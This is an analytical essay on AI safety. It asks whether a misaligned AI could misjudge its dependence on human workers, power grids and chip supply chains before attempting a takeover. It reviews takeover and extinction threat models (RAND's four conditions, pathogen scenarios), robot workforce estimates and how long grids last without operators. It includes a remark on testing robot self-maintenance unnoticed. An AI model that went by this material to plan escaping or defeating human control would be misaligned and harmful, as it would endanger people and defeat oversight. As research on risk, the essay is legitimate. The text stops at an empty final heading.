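# How a Misaligned AI Could Misjudge Its Dependence on Human Labor and Supply Chains

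## What AI systems need from people, and what they could get wrong

AI models run on specialized chips in large, cooled buildings that draw electricity around the clock, and people make, install and repair almost all of this equipment. This dependence matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, where one debate is whether an advanced system might one day try to seize control from humanity. A system that killed or disabled its human workers before machines could replace them would eventually lose its own power and hardware. An early system might not see this danger, though some writers take comfort in the idea that a clever one presumably would, and would hold back.

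Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen without anyone wanting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. A *takeover attempt* is an effort by one or more AI systems to take decisive control from humans against their will. In *Without specific countermeasures*, published on Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI risks, described a takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems." An attempt is *premature* if the AI makes it before it can win, or before it can keep itself running after winning.

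No AI system has made this mistake. The argument that one could rests on analogies with human conduct, models of how decisions go wrong, and indirect evidence from tests of narrower abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that current systems show early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but not at sufficient levels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agreed in August. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible," which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability, and they looked only at systems available up to mid-2025. None of the eight properties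 is an AI's understanding of its own physical needs. The closest is situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The evidence leaned slightly against models having it, though Uuk and colleagues warn that this rating is the most sensitive to the scoring method.

### From a running model back to the mine

When a model answers a question, the computation happens on chips in a data center, where technicians replace failed parts and keep the cooling and the network running. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an essay by someone who supported Google's data center hardware, says that "hardware sucks, machines break all the time." The electricity comes from a power plant, where operators run the equipment and repair crews fit spare parts that other people made. The chips come from a fabrication plant, or fab, where engineers adjust and repair some of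 the most complicated machines in existence, often on night shifts. The silicon in the chips began as very pure quartz, which miners dug from a few specialized mines.

The supply chain behind AI has many side branches. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee lists people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber optic cable and people who crawl under buildings to connect it. He points out that if a needed material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running, and Lee agrees. She would like someone to map the whole chain and count the workers at each stage. An AI that wanted to know how many people it could do without would have to do much of that work itself.

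### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed calling a population of AI systems *self-sufficient* once it no longer depends on people, meaning that if every human dropped dead, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." The definition covers robots, factories and power plants as well as software. Self-sufficiency therefore requires much more than what safety researchers usually call autonomous replication, in which a model copies its own files to another computer. The copied model still depends on people to keep that computer working.

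According to Cotra, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out, from the turbines to the roof of the data center, just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and add power sources. Software improvements might let them run more copies on the same hardware for a while, but Cotra expects those improvements to run out.

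An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what has been deployed as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose a model could run every power plant through robots, but people still do that work because nobody has installed the robots. If everyone died, the model might not be able to build and install enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers the deployment requirement a strength of the definition because she expects companies to automate the supply chain quickly once AI can do the work. Lee expects people and robots to keep working side by side because automating 95 to 99 percent of a job and paying a person for the rest is often cheaper than automating all of it. Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient therefore differ by decades.

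An AI could judge its own skills perfectly and still be wrong about whether it could survive without people, because that also depends on how many working robots have been deployed and where. Cotra also expects a period when robots do much of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. An AI could most easily make an honest mistake about its dependence on people during that period.

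### The argument from suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses this dependence to argue against one extinction scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power plants and make the replacement parts. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and their supply chain has only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the know-how is *tacit knowledge*, the working skill that experienced engineers carry in their heads and pass on through apprenticeship. AI Impacts concludes that killing all humans would be suicidal for any AI with long-term goals, because it would destroy the system that sustains the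 AI.

AI Impacts considers several ways the AI might solve this problem. It might work out how to do everything itself, but unless it had tried first, it would be risking its future on untested skills. It might enslave or persuade the people with the right skills, but they are numerous and widely dispersed, which makes them much harder to win over than a small chosen group. One reader objected that the essay misses obvious partial remedies because it never considers how the AI would try to solve these problems. The objection has some merit, since an AI with large stockpiles and some automated industry might have years to learn the remaining skills. But it would be relying on its own estimate that it could learn them in time.

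The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found the same dependence on people when it tried to describe how AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on the resulting May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The report concluded that nuclear war would not kill everyone. Engineered pathogens might come close, but even one that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Extreme warming from manufactured greenhouse gases could also cause extinction, if the AI could hide production on an enormous scale.

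The team found four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any of them would fail. On the last, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down."

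RAND asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Its fourth condition is therefore an obstacle to extinction but not to an attempt. An AI that met the other three and wrongly believed it met the fourth could release a pathogen, kill a large part of humanity, and then lose power as the grid failed.

An AI could take power and still keep its workforce. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly hold control while people still did key physical work. An AI would risk destroying itself if it wrongly believed it could do without its workers, or if its methods killed more of them than it planned.

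### What the argument takes for granted

According to the argument from suicide, an AI will not kill everyone because it would die too. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, must survive to pursue them, and needs people to survive. It also assumes that the AI knows it needs people, a premise that AI Impacts does not list. Without that knowledge, the AI may kill everyone even if the other premises are true, because its choice depends on what it believes about its need for people.

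In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explicitly assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and that its view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated," meaning that the probabilities it assigns roughly match how often the predicted things happen. He makes the assumption to keep the analysis simple and says it can be relaxed.

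*Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, supposes that the leading AIs will differ widely in how wisely they judge their own abilities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas.) Some AI may then believe it can take over the world before any AI really can. One possible outcome is that it dies because it cannot maintain its technology. The questioner's gut feeling puts the chance of something like this at over 10 percent, given fairly specific assumptions about the pace and variety of AI development.

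One respondent found it hard to imagine a system both that intelligent and that wrong, and expected training to weed out badly calibrated AIs, for instance because they would lose money on the stock market. This is the best reason to doubt the whole scenario. The argument works well for predictions that an AI makes often and can check soon afterward. But nobody has ever tested whether a power grid and a chip industry would survive the loss of their workers, so good results on the stock market would not tell an AI much about that.

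### Three errors

Two lengths of time decide whether an AI outlives its workforce. *Unattended operating time* is how long power and computing hardware would keep working without human labor. *Time to self-sufficiency* is how long the AI would need, from a given start, to do all the necessary human work itself. With U for the first and S for the second, the AI survives only if

S < U.

The fatal mistake is to believe this condition holds when it doesn't. It must hold for each essential job separately, because the grid may fail long before the chips do. If the AI masters even one of those jobs too late, it will stop running.

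An AI could overestimate what robots can do, and so make S too small. Lee compares a prototype robot, which runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades. Robots can already walk and pick things up, but fine handling is much harder for them. An AI that counted each humanoid robot as one worker would overestimate its workforce and overlook the attendants the robots need.

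An AI could also be right about the robots but underestimate how much maintenance there is to do. Cotra compares the upkeep of an AI civilization to a living body's constant fight against decay. Robots add to the work because they also break. In Lee's example, a motor in a robot's elbow wears down after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory. An AI that overlooked small repairs would set U too high. It would also set S too low if it left those repairs out of its list of jobs to learn.

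The third error is misjudging how far the loss of one part of the chip and power supply would stop the others. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough system could recover the rest by trial and error. An AI would have less room for trial and error with its power supply. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* notes that an AI, unlike a person, needs electricity constantly.

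These errors can compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware would run for one year unattended and the AI would need eight years to replace its workers. If it overrates robots by a factor of two, it expects to need four years. If it also overlooks half the difficulty of restarting chip production, it expects to need only two. If it then underestimates how much maintenance the hardware needs, it may expect the hardware to last two years and wrongly conclude that it could replace its workers in time. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so much depends on whether an AI's mistakes tend to make it underestimate its dependence on people. Experience also corrects some errors faster than others. An AI could learn within an afternoon that a robot drops things, but it may not discover a weakness in a supply chain until a part fails to arrive.

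### Indifference to survival

An AI could bring about the same outcome without any error of fact. AI Impacts distinguishes this case as murder-suicide, which some humans commit knowing that they will die. An AI might not value its own survival, or it might want destruction as an end in itself. It might also care only about the near future. Carlsmith observes that a takeover makes sense for an AI only if its goals extend far enough into the future for the plan to succeed and the power to be useful. Goals that extended two years ahead might be enough, and would give the AI no reason to mind that its chips would wear out in six. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seek power, which makes this case less likely but does not rule it out.

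In one in-between case, the system never estimates its dependence on people at all. The case comes from a reader's comment on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts essay. The reader imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI program that a user set up in 2023 with the instruction to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of the evil machine without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a good share of the world's computing and power. Later it needs maintenance and tries to reach the right people, but nobody is left to pick up the phone. The reader calls this a "nuclear meltdown rather than nuclear war" kind of outcome.

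Accurate information about power plants and fabs could stop an AI that aims to survive and has its facts wrong, but it would not stop one that does not have that aim.

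## How many robots there are and what they can do

To judge whether it could survive the loss of its human workers, an AI would have to estimate how much of their labor its robots could replace. The number of robots in the world is only a starting point. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park would be useful at a power plant only if the AI could control it, get it there and keep it running, and if the robot could do the work.

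### From robots to effective workers

One simple way to make the estimate is to multiply the number of robots by everything that limits their usefulness:

E = N × A × T × P × U × (1 − R)

E is the number of *effective workers*, the number of people whose work the fleet could do. N is the number of usable robots, A is the share of them the AI can command, and T is the share of the necessary tasks a robot can do without help. P is a robot's daily output on those tasks divided by a person's, and it can exceed 1 if the robot works through the night. U is the share of time a robot is in service, which equals F / (F + D), where F is the number of hours between failures and D is the number of hours lost to each failure. R is the share of the fleet's labor used to repair the fleet.

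Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI counts 100,000 humanoid robots.

| Factor | Value | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| N, usable robots | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| A, share the AI can command | 1/2 | 50,000 |
| T, share of tasks a robot can do | 1/5 | 10,000 |
| P, output compared with a person's | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| U, with a 50-hour stoppage after every 200 hours of work | 4/5 | 4,000 |
| 1 − R, if repairs take a quarter of the fleet's labor | 3/4 | 3,000 |

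No single factor in the table is disastrous, but together they remove 97 percent of the workforce. Because the factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. An AI that overestimated each of the last five factors by 20 percent would expect about 7,500 workers, two and a half times the true number.

Even the correct answer of 3,000 could mislead. T treats all tasks as interchangeable, so a fleet that could do everything except replace a failed transformer would score close to 1 and still lose power when a transformer failed. The last line also assumes that robots can repair robots. If only people can repair them, the fleet starts to shrink once the people are gone. If each robot works 16 hours a day and fails at random, on average once per 200 working hours, about nine in ten robots would have stopped within a month.

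An early AI system would more likely depend on robots that belong to many different owners than raise A by building its own fleet. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would notice the AI building an ordinary robot industry and attack the project before the AI had finished.

### Robots announced, shipped and at work

Most factory robots are mechanical arms that stay in one place. Around 5 million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry worldwide. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026. About 59 percent of newly installed robots handle materials or tend machines and 16 percent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's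 *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Such a robot may outperform any person at its own station, but it can't walk over to a broken pump. If an AI put all 5 million into the formula, N would be huge but T would be tiny.

Humanoid robots, which can in principle use buildings and tools made for people, are much rarer. Company targets are a poor guide to how many exist. Tesla aimed to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025, according to Future Markets, Inc.'s *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036*, but shipped only about 150, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). The Shanghai company AgiBot had the same target and slightly exceeded it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026,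 but the Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported that it had made 20,000 in total by September.

Even so, shipments are growing very fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to the latest figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

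Estimates of sales and shipments in 2025 differ. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives about 7,000 sales. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's estimate of more than 13,000 shipments, and CGTN (2026) cites an estimate of about 18,000 from another firm, IDC. Definitions explain some of the gap, since the federation counts only robots that are taller than 140 centimeters and intended for commercial and professional use, and many of the bestselling models are small.

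Far fewer humanoids do productive work than are shipped. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, research and the collection of training data took more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode (2026) reports that over 70 percent of shipments in the same months went to "industrial and commercial applications," but that category may well include shop greeters and hired performers. In The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, says that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work and that carmakers were trying out single- or double-digit numbers of them per plant. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026)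 estimates that only about a tenth of the humanoids produced were in real operations by 2025.

Thousands of humanoid robots probably now work in factories and warehouses, though Counterpoint still describes most of the projects using them as experimental. The International Federation of Robotics notes that most current uses are specialized and often need a human to steer the robot remotely, so some of these robots would stop working if their operators did.

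### Output, batteries and breakdowns

Michael Tam, chief brand officer of UBTech, another large Chinese manufacturer, said that the company's Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech wants to reach 80 percent by 2027. As of early 2026, people also had to change the robot's hands between tasks, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*.

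Batteries limit most humanoids to a few hours of active work. Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, keeps 60 minutes of charge in reserve so that an unexpected pause doesn't strand it mid-task, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The problem looks solvable, since the Walker S2 swaps its own battery and can run almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS also reports that Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2s for its semiconductor plants. An AI might take this as evidence that robots can run a chip plant, but the purchase doesn't show which jobs they do there.

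Robots can already be highly reliable on narrow tasks. IIoT World reports that AgiBot's G2 loads and unloads tablets at a test station with a success rate above 99.9 percent, at 310 units an hour. At that speed, one failure in a thousand would mean a failed item roughly every three hours, which a person or another machine would have to deal with. The American company Figure AI has reported about 200 hours of continuous parcel sorting by several robots without operators, according to Kommersant's *IFR* (2026).

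Just over 80 percent of Figure's new robots pass final inspection, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. An earlier Figure model ran for about 1,250 hours in 11 months at a BMW plant, an average of under four hours a day. The total comes from a software vendor's blog, iFactory's *How Humanoid Robots Are Transforming Manufacturing Operations (2026 Guide)* (2026), which doesn't specify whether the robots were broken or off shift the rest of the time.

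None of these figures gives F, the hours between failures. Makers of conventional industrial robots publish claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, which Sickler (2019) disputes in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*. Even 40,000 hours is more than four and a half years of nonstop work. Humanoids have many more joints and tend to fall over, so an AI that used even this lowest figure for them could be wrong by a very large factor.

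### The argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars going into their training. According to a summary of his main argument by Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, human touch is very rich, and engineers lack sensors that could record the signals that guide a person's hands, so robots have no such data to learn from. A video of someone picking up an egg, for example, shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

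One reply is that robots may not need a human sense of touch. Self-driving cars compensate for cameras that are worse than the human eye by using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared in the same way. Toyota's experimental robot ELEY has only two fingers on each arm, yet it learned to fold T-shirts almost without error after 1,500 repetitions in two weeks, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. Lee, who mostly shares Brooks's doubts, suggests getting around the problem by redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs.

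These are good replies for a factory that repeats the same motions all day, but they help less with repair work, where the robot may not have practiced fixing the next fault 1,500 times. Bigger knobs would make repairs easier, but someone has to fit them, and an AI that needed human labor to do this would have to finish before it lost its workers. Brooks himself expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

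### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee look at much the same evidence but arrive at very different dates. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and says it could well happen sooner. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

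Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because of their bad "brains" rather than their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful, and a model that improved quickly could have a sizable workforce of already-built robots available to it. She expects general-purpose robot skills to develop as language skills did, when broad training produced coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. She also leaves open the possibility that very capable AI systems would develop small self-replicating machines inspired by biology instead of using humanoids.

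Lee blames the robots' bodies, above all their energy use, durability and repair costs. He became cautious after an earlier prediction about delivery robots proved too optimistic. Six years before the conversation, he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since they needed no major breakthrough, but he suspects some mixture of reliability engineering, human labor for maintenance, and thin profits.

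Lee expects the same slowdown with humanoids. He thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He also expects people to keep doing the last 1 percent of each job, such as setting a box of parts beside a fixed robot arm. He recalls that ten years ago, software from the driverless-taxi company Waymo handled 99 percent of cases, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

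Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady yearly doubling if the robots were good enough. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that every year, the total passes 10 million in 2033, provided none wear out. If each robot is worth only 3 percent of a worker, as in the example above, the fleet reaches the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2038. So under steady doubling, even overestimating each robot's worth thirtyfold makes the predicted date only about five years too early. Lee accepts that manufacturing follows predictable curves once it gets going, but not that repairability does, and the calculation fails if robots wear out almost as fast as factories make them. Steady doubling is also uncertain, since it would mean more than 25 million shipments in 2035, and Interact Analysis forecasts just over 700,000.

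Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. The 2026 shipments partly meet that test. He also wanted to see cost and repairability improve, but there is little public evidence on either. Cotra's forecast therefore looks stronger on the number of robots than on how long they will last. An AI could reasonably accept either forecast, but if it acted on Cotra's and Lee's proved correct, it would have acted decades too early.

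### What a model might learn about robots

An AI model learns much of what it knows about robots from text and video, which could lead it to overrate them. This is an inference from the kind of material models learn from, not an experimental result. Companies announce more robots than they deliver, and news stories misreport the announcements. In September 2026, La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reported that Toyota might need about 400,000 robots from 2028 on, that most would be ordinary industrial machines, and that the company had not approved a budget. Ekonomim and Vedomosti both reported 400,000 humanoids, although the Vedomosti article also put worldwide humanoid shipments at 38,000 for nine months. A model that learned from all three stories would see the wrong version more often than the right one.

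Demonstration videos could mislead in a similar way. A company chooses which take to publish, and the clip may leave out the failed attempts, the remote operator or the technician who replaced the robot's hand. If Brooks is right about touch, the video also leaves out what makes the task hard. A model trained on thousands of such clips could learn what a successful attempt looks like but not how often attempts succeed.

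Training can also make a model underrate robots, because the industry keeps growing after the training data end. According to TechNode, manufacturers shipped about 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026. A model that knew only the earlier figure would underestimate shipments by a factor of almost four a year later. Human experts have also underestimated the industry. Fortune reported in June that the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoids for all of 2026, but Chinese companies had probably passed that total by the end of September.

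Old data mostly make N too small, which would make an AI more likely to wait. Announcements and polished videos make T, P and U too large, which would make it more likely to act. A web search can update N in seconds but helps much less with F and R, because the robot fleets that people write about are maintained by human technicians. To measure F and R directly, an AI would have to let robots run and repair a plant by themselves for months, which would be hard to do without anyone noticing.

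## How long power, data centers and chips last without people

An AI that killed its workforce could keep running only if robots took over the work before its equipment stopped. The chips that run AI models can work for years, but the electricity could fail within a day of losing the people who supply it. The AI would therefore need robots that could keep the power on long before it needed robots that could make chips.

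### Power plants and their fuel

*When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* gives an unusually detailed estimate of how long the electricity would last. In it, SDStaff Una answers a reader of The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, who asked how long his hydroelectric company would keep supplying him after most people had turned into zombies. Una had spent many months in power plant control rooms and consulted nuclear plant operators and other experts. But the answer is informal, and it was written some time after the North American blackout of August 2003, at a time when coal plants generated about half of American electricity.

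Two other sources cover how long backup power lasts when the grid fails. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) gives times for diesel generators and microgrids, which are small local grids with their own power sources. The infrastructure website Practical Engineering (2022) gives times for the batteries at telecommunications sites.

| Equipment | Time it might run without people | Estimate from |
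|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12 to 18 hours | SDStaff Una |
| Gas plant that also uses steam | 1 or 2 days | SDStaff Una |
| Pressure in gas pipelines | 1 to 3 days | SDStaff Una |
| Nuclear plant | a few days to a week | SDStaff Una |
| Hydroelectric plant | days or weeks | SDStaff Una |
| Telecommunications batteries | 4 to 8 hours | Practical Engineering |
| Diesel backup generator | 1 or 2 days | National Geographic |
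| Microgrid with solar panels and batteries | days, weeks or possibly years | National Geographic |

Coal plants stop early because they need constant attention. Their operators respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, and someone has to bulldoze coal from the pile outside onto a conveyor. Gas turbines need much less attention. At one plant where Una worked, turbines of the simplest type ran almost unattended for three days at a time. But gas arrives by pipeline, and some pipeline equipment runs on electricity, so losing a few power plants could cut off fuel to many others. Hydroelectric plants have few controls and often hold weeks or months of water behind the dam.

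An AI that relied on published fuel figures would greatly overestimate how long power plants can run without people. According to Una, coal plants keep roughly 45 to 60 days of coal on site, and a nuclear reactor typically runs for 500 days between refuelings. Yet Una expects that without people, many coal plants would stop within 18 hours and a nuclear plant within about a week. Fuel would matter more if operators got some warning and stayed at work, because they could then split the grid into separate islands, switch off nonessential alarms and keep some nuclear plants going for a year or more.

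The plants would probably stop sooner than the table suggests, because they share a grid. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, much of the system would be unstable within twelve, and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within a day. In August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain the failure. The operators isolated a large area of western New York, which kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running, and later used it to restart the rest. Una points out that this area would not have been isolated if nobody had been in the control rooms.

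Plants are more automated now, and wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, so some of these times may be too short. But the estimate for the grid would have to be too short by a factor of several hundred for the grid to last a year without people.

Data centers often have their own diesel generators. National Geographic reports that such generators have a 40 percent failure rate and that most can run for only a day or so before somebody has to refill the tank and check the oil. A large data center may well do better than the hospitals and military bases discussed in the article, but it still needs fuel trucks. The telecommunications batteries could run out even sooner, so an AI that controlled its robots over the public network might lose contact with many of them on the first day.

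A microgrid needs no fuel and little supervision, so it looks like a much better choice for an AI. But the article's range of "days, weeks or possibly years" is too wide to be a useful estimate. The article also describes a microgrid that serves a community, while a large AI data center can draw as much power as a city.

### How Spain and Portugal went dark

On April 28, 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds while their operators were at work. More than 50 million people lost electricity. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated and published its final report in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the collapse in detail.

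The voltage had risen too high. Grid operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so the voltage rises when that equipment disconnects. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell.

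In the half hour before the collapse, power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting power lines, which also raised voltages. Shortly after 12:32, voltages began to climb quickly. At 12:32:57, a protective system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, two substations near Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and within another two seconds wind and solar plants in several regions lost 928 more. Each loss raised the voltage further and set off the next. By 12:33:24, the last connection to France had failed.

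Automatic systems began cutting off customers as their designers intended, but the designers had prepared for a power shortage, not a voltage surge. Spain also had spare shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, shows that only about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time.

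Software can switch on a reactor far faster than a person can decide to, and the panel recommends automating the switching. An AI that read the panel's report might reasonably conclude that it would run a grid better than people do.

Restarting the grid was much harder to automate. Most power plants need electricity to start, so a dark grid has to draw power from a neighboring grid or begin with the few plants that can start without it, which engineers call a black start. The first Spanish substation came back after ten minutes through a line from France, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). ENTSO-E (2025) reports that the two plants in Portugal equipped for a black start succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Black starts also failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other parts of Spain, where operators had to bring in power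 from neighboring areas. Telephone systems failed at power plants and local distribution companies, which slowed the restart further.

People also underestimated how long the repair would take. Initial estimates were up to 10 hours, according to Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain*. By 10 p.m., nine and a half hours after the collapse, operators were meeting almost half of Spain's demand, according to Modern Power Systems. They had restored 99.95 percent by 7 a.m., after eighteen and a half hours. This was a success by international standards, and France and Morocco helped by supplying power. If every grid lost its operators at once, there would be no working grid nearby to provide that help.

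The investigation also showed that documents can describe a working grid poorly. Some generators disconnected too early because their protection settings were below the limits in the rules. Grid operators could not see or control most of the small rooftop solar systems, which also disconnected as the voltage rose. An AI that had studied the official rules would have expected a sturdier grid than Spain had. Records of earlier blackouts would not have corrected this expectation, because this was the first European blackout of its kind. Besides the 49 experts on the European panel, more than 75 people in six teams worked on the Spanish government's inquiry, according to La Moncloa (2025).

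Meanwhile, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports that some commentators wrongly blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in the grid's frequency. In the panel's simulations, much more inertia would not have prevented the collapse. A model that learned about the blackout from the first weeks of news coverage might have tried to protect itself from the wrong problem.

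### The people who run the grid

In March 2020, 37 employees of NYISO, which runs New York's power grid, moved into trailers at its two control centers to avoid catching COVID-19 and stayed for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists them as 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers. In NYISO's *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*, the executive in charge of operations compares a grid without operators to a plane without pilots.

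The 37 people running New York's grid could live in trailers only because thousands of others kept working at power plants, on power lines and in fuel supply. An AI that overlooked those workers might conclude from these numbers that it could run the grid with 37 people, or with none, since operators mostly read data and give instructions. NERC (2020), which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, described the basic danger of the pandemic as a shortage of critical staff to operate and maintain the system. It also warned of delayed maintenance, whose effects can take a long time to appear.

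Low demand for electricity can also make voltage spike. When the lockdown closed offices and shops, demand fell, and New York's operators had to pay more attention to keeping voltage within safe limits. If most customers died, demand might fall much further and faster, with nobody to adjust the voltage. That could plausibly start a cascade like the one in the Iberian blackout, although that blackout had different causes.

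Even a partial loss of staff can stop a plant. According to figures in *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), refineries would have to shut down after losing 30 percent of their employees, and about 90 percent of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical to running it. A refinery with 70 percent of its staff would therefore produce nothing, and an AI that expected 70 percent of the usual output would get no diesel from it for its backup generators. Many data centers also depend on water for cooling.

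An AI would find little research on such thresholds. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) observes that most if not all studies of grid resilience deal with extreme weather or cyberattacks, and calls the literature on the human side "very poor." During the pandemic, people went to great lengths to protect grid operators from infection, and the power stayed on. An AI that overlooked those efforts could easily conclude that power grids can cope with a pandemic without them.

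### Servers that nobody repairs

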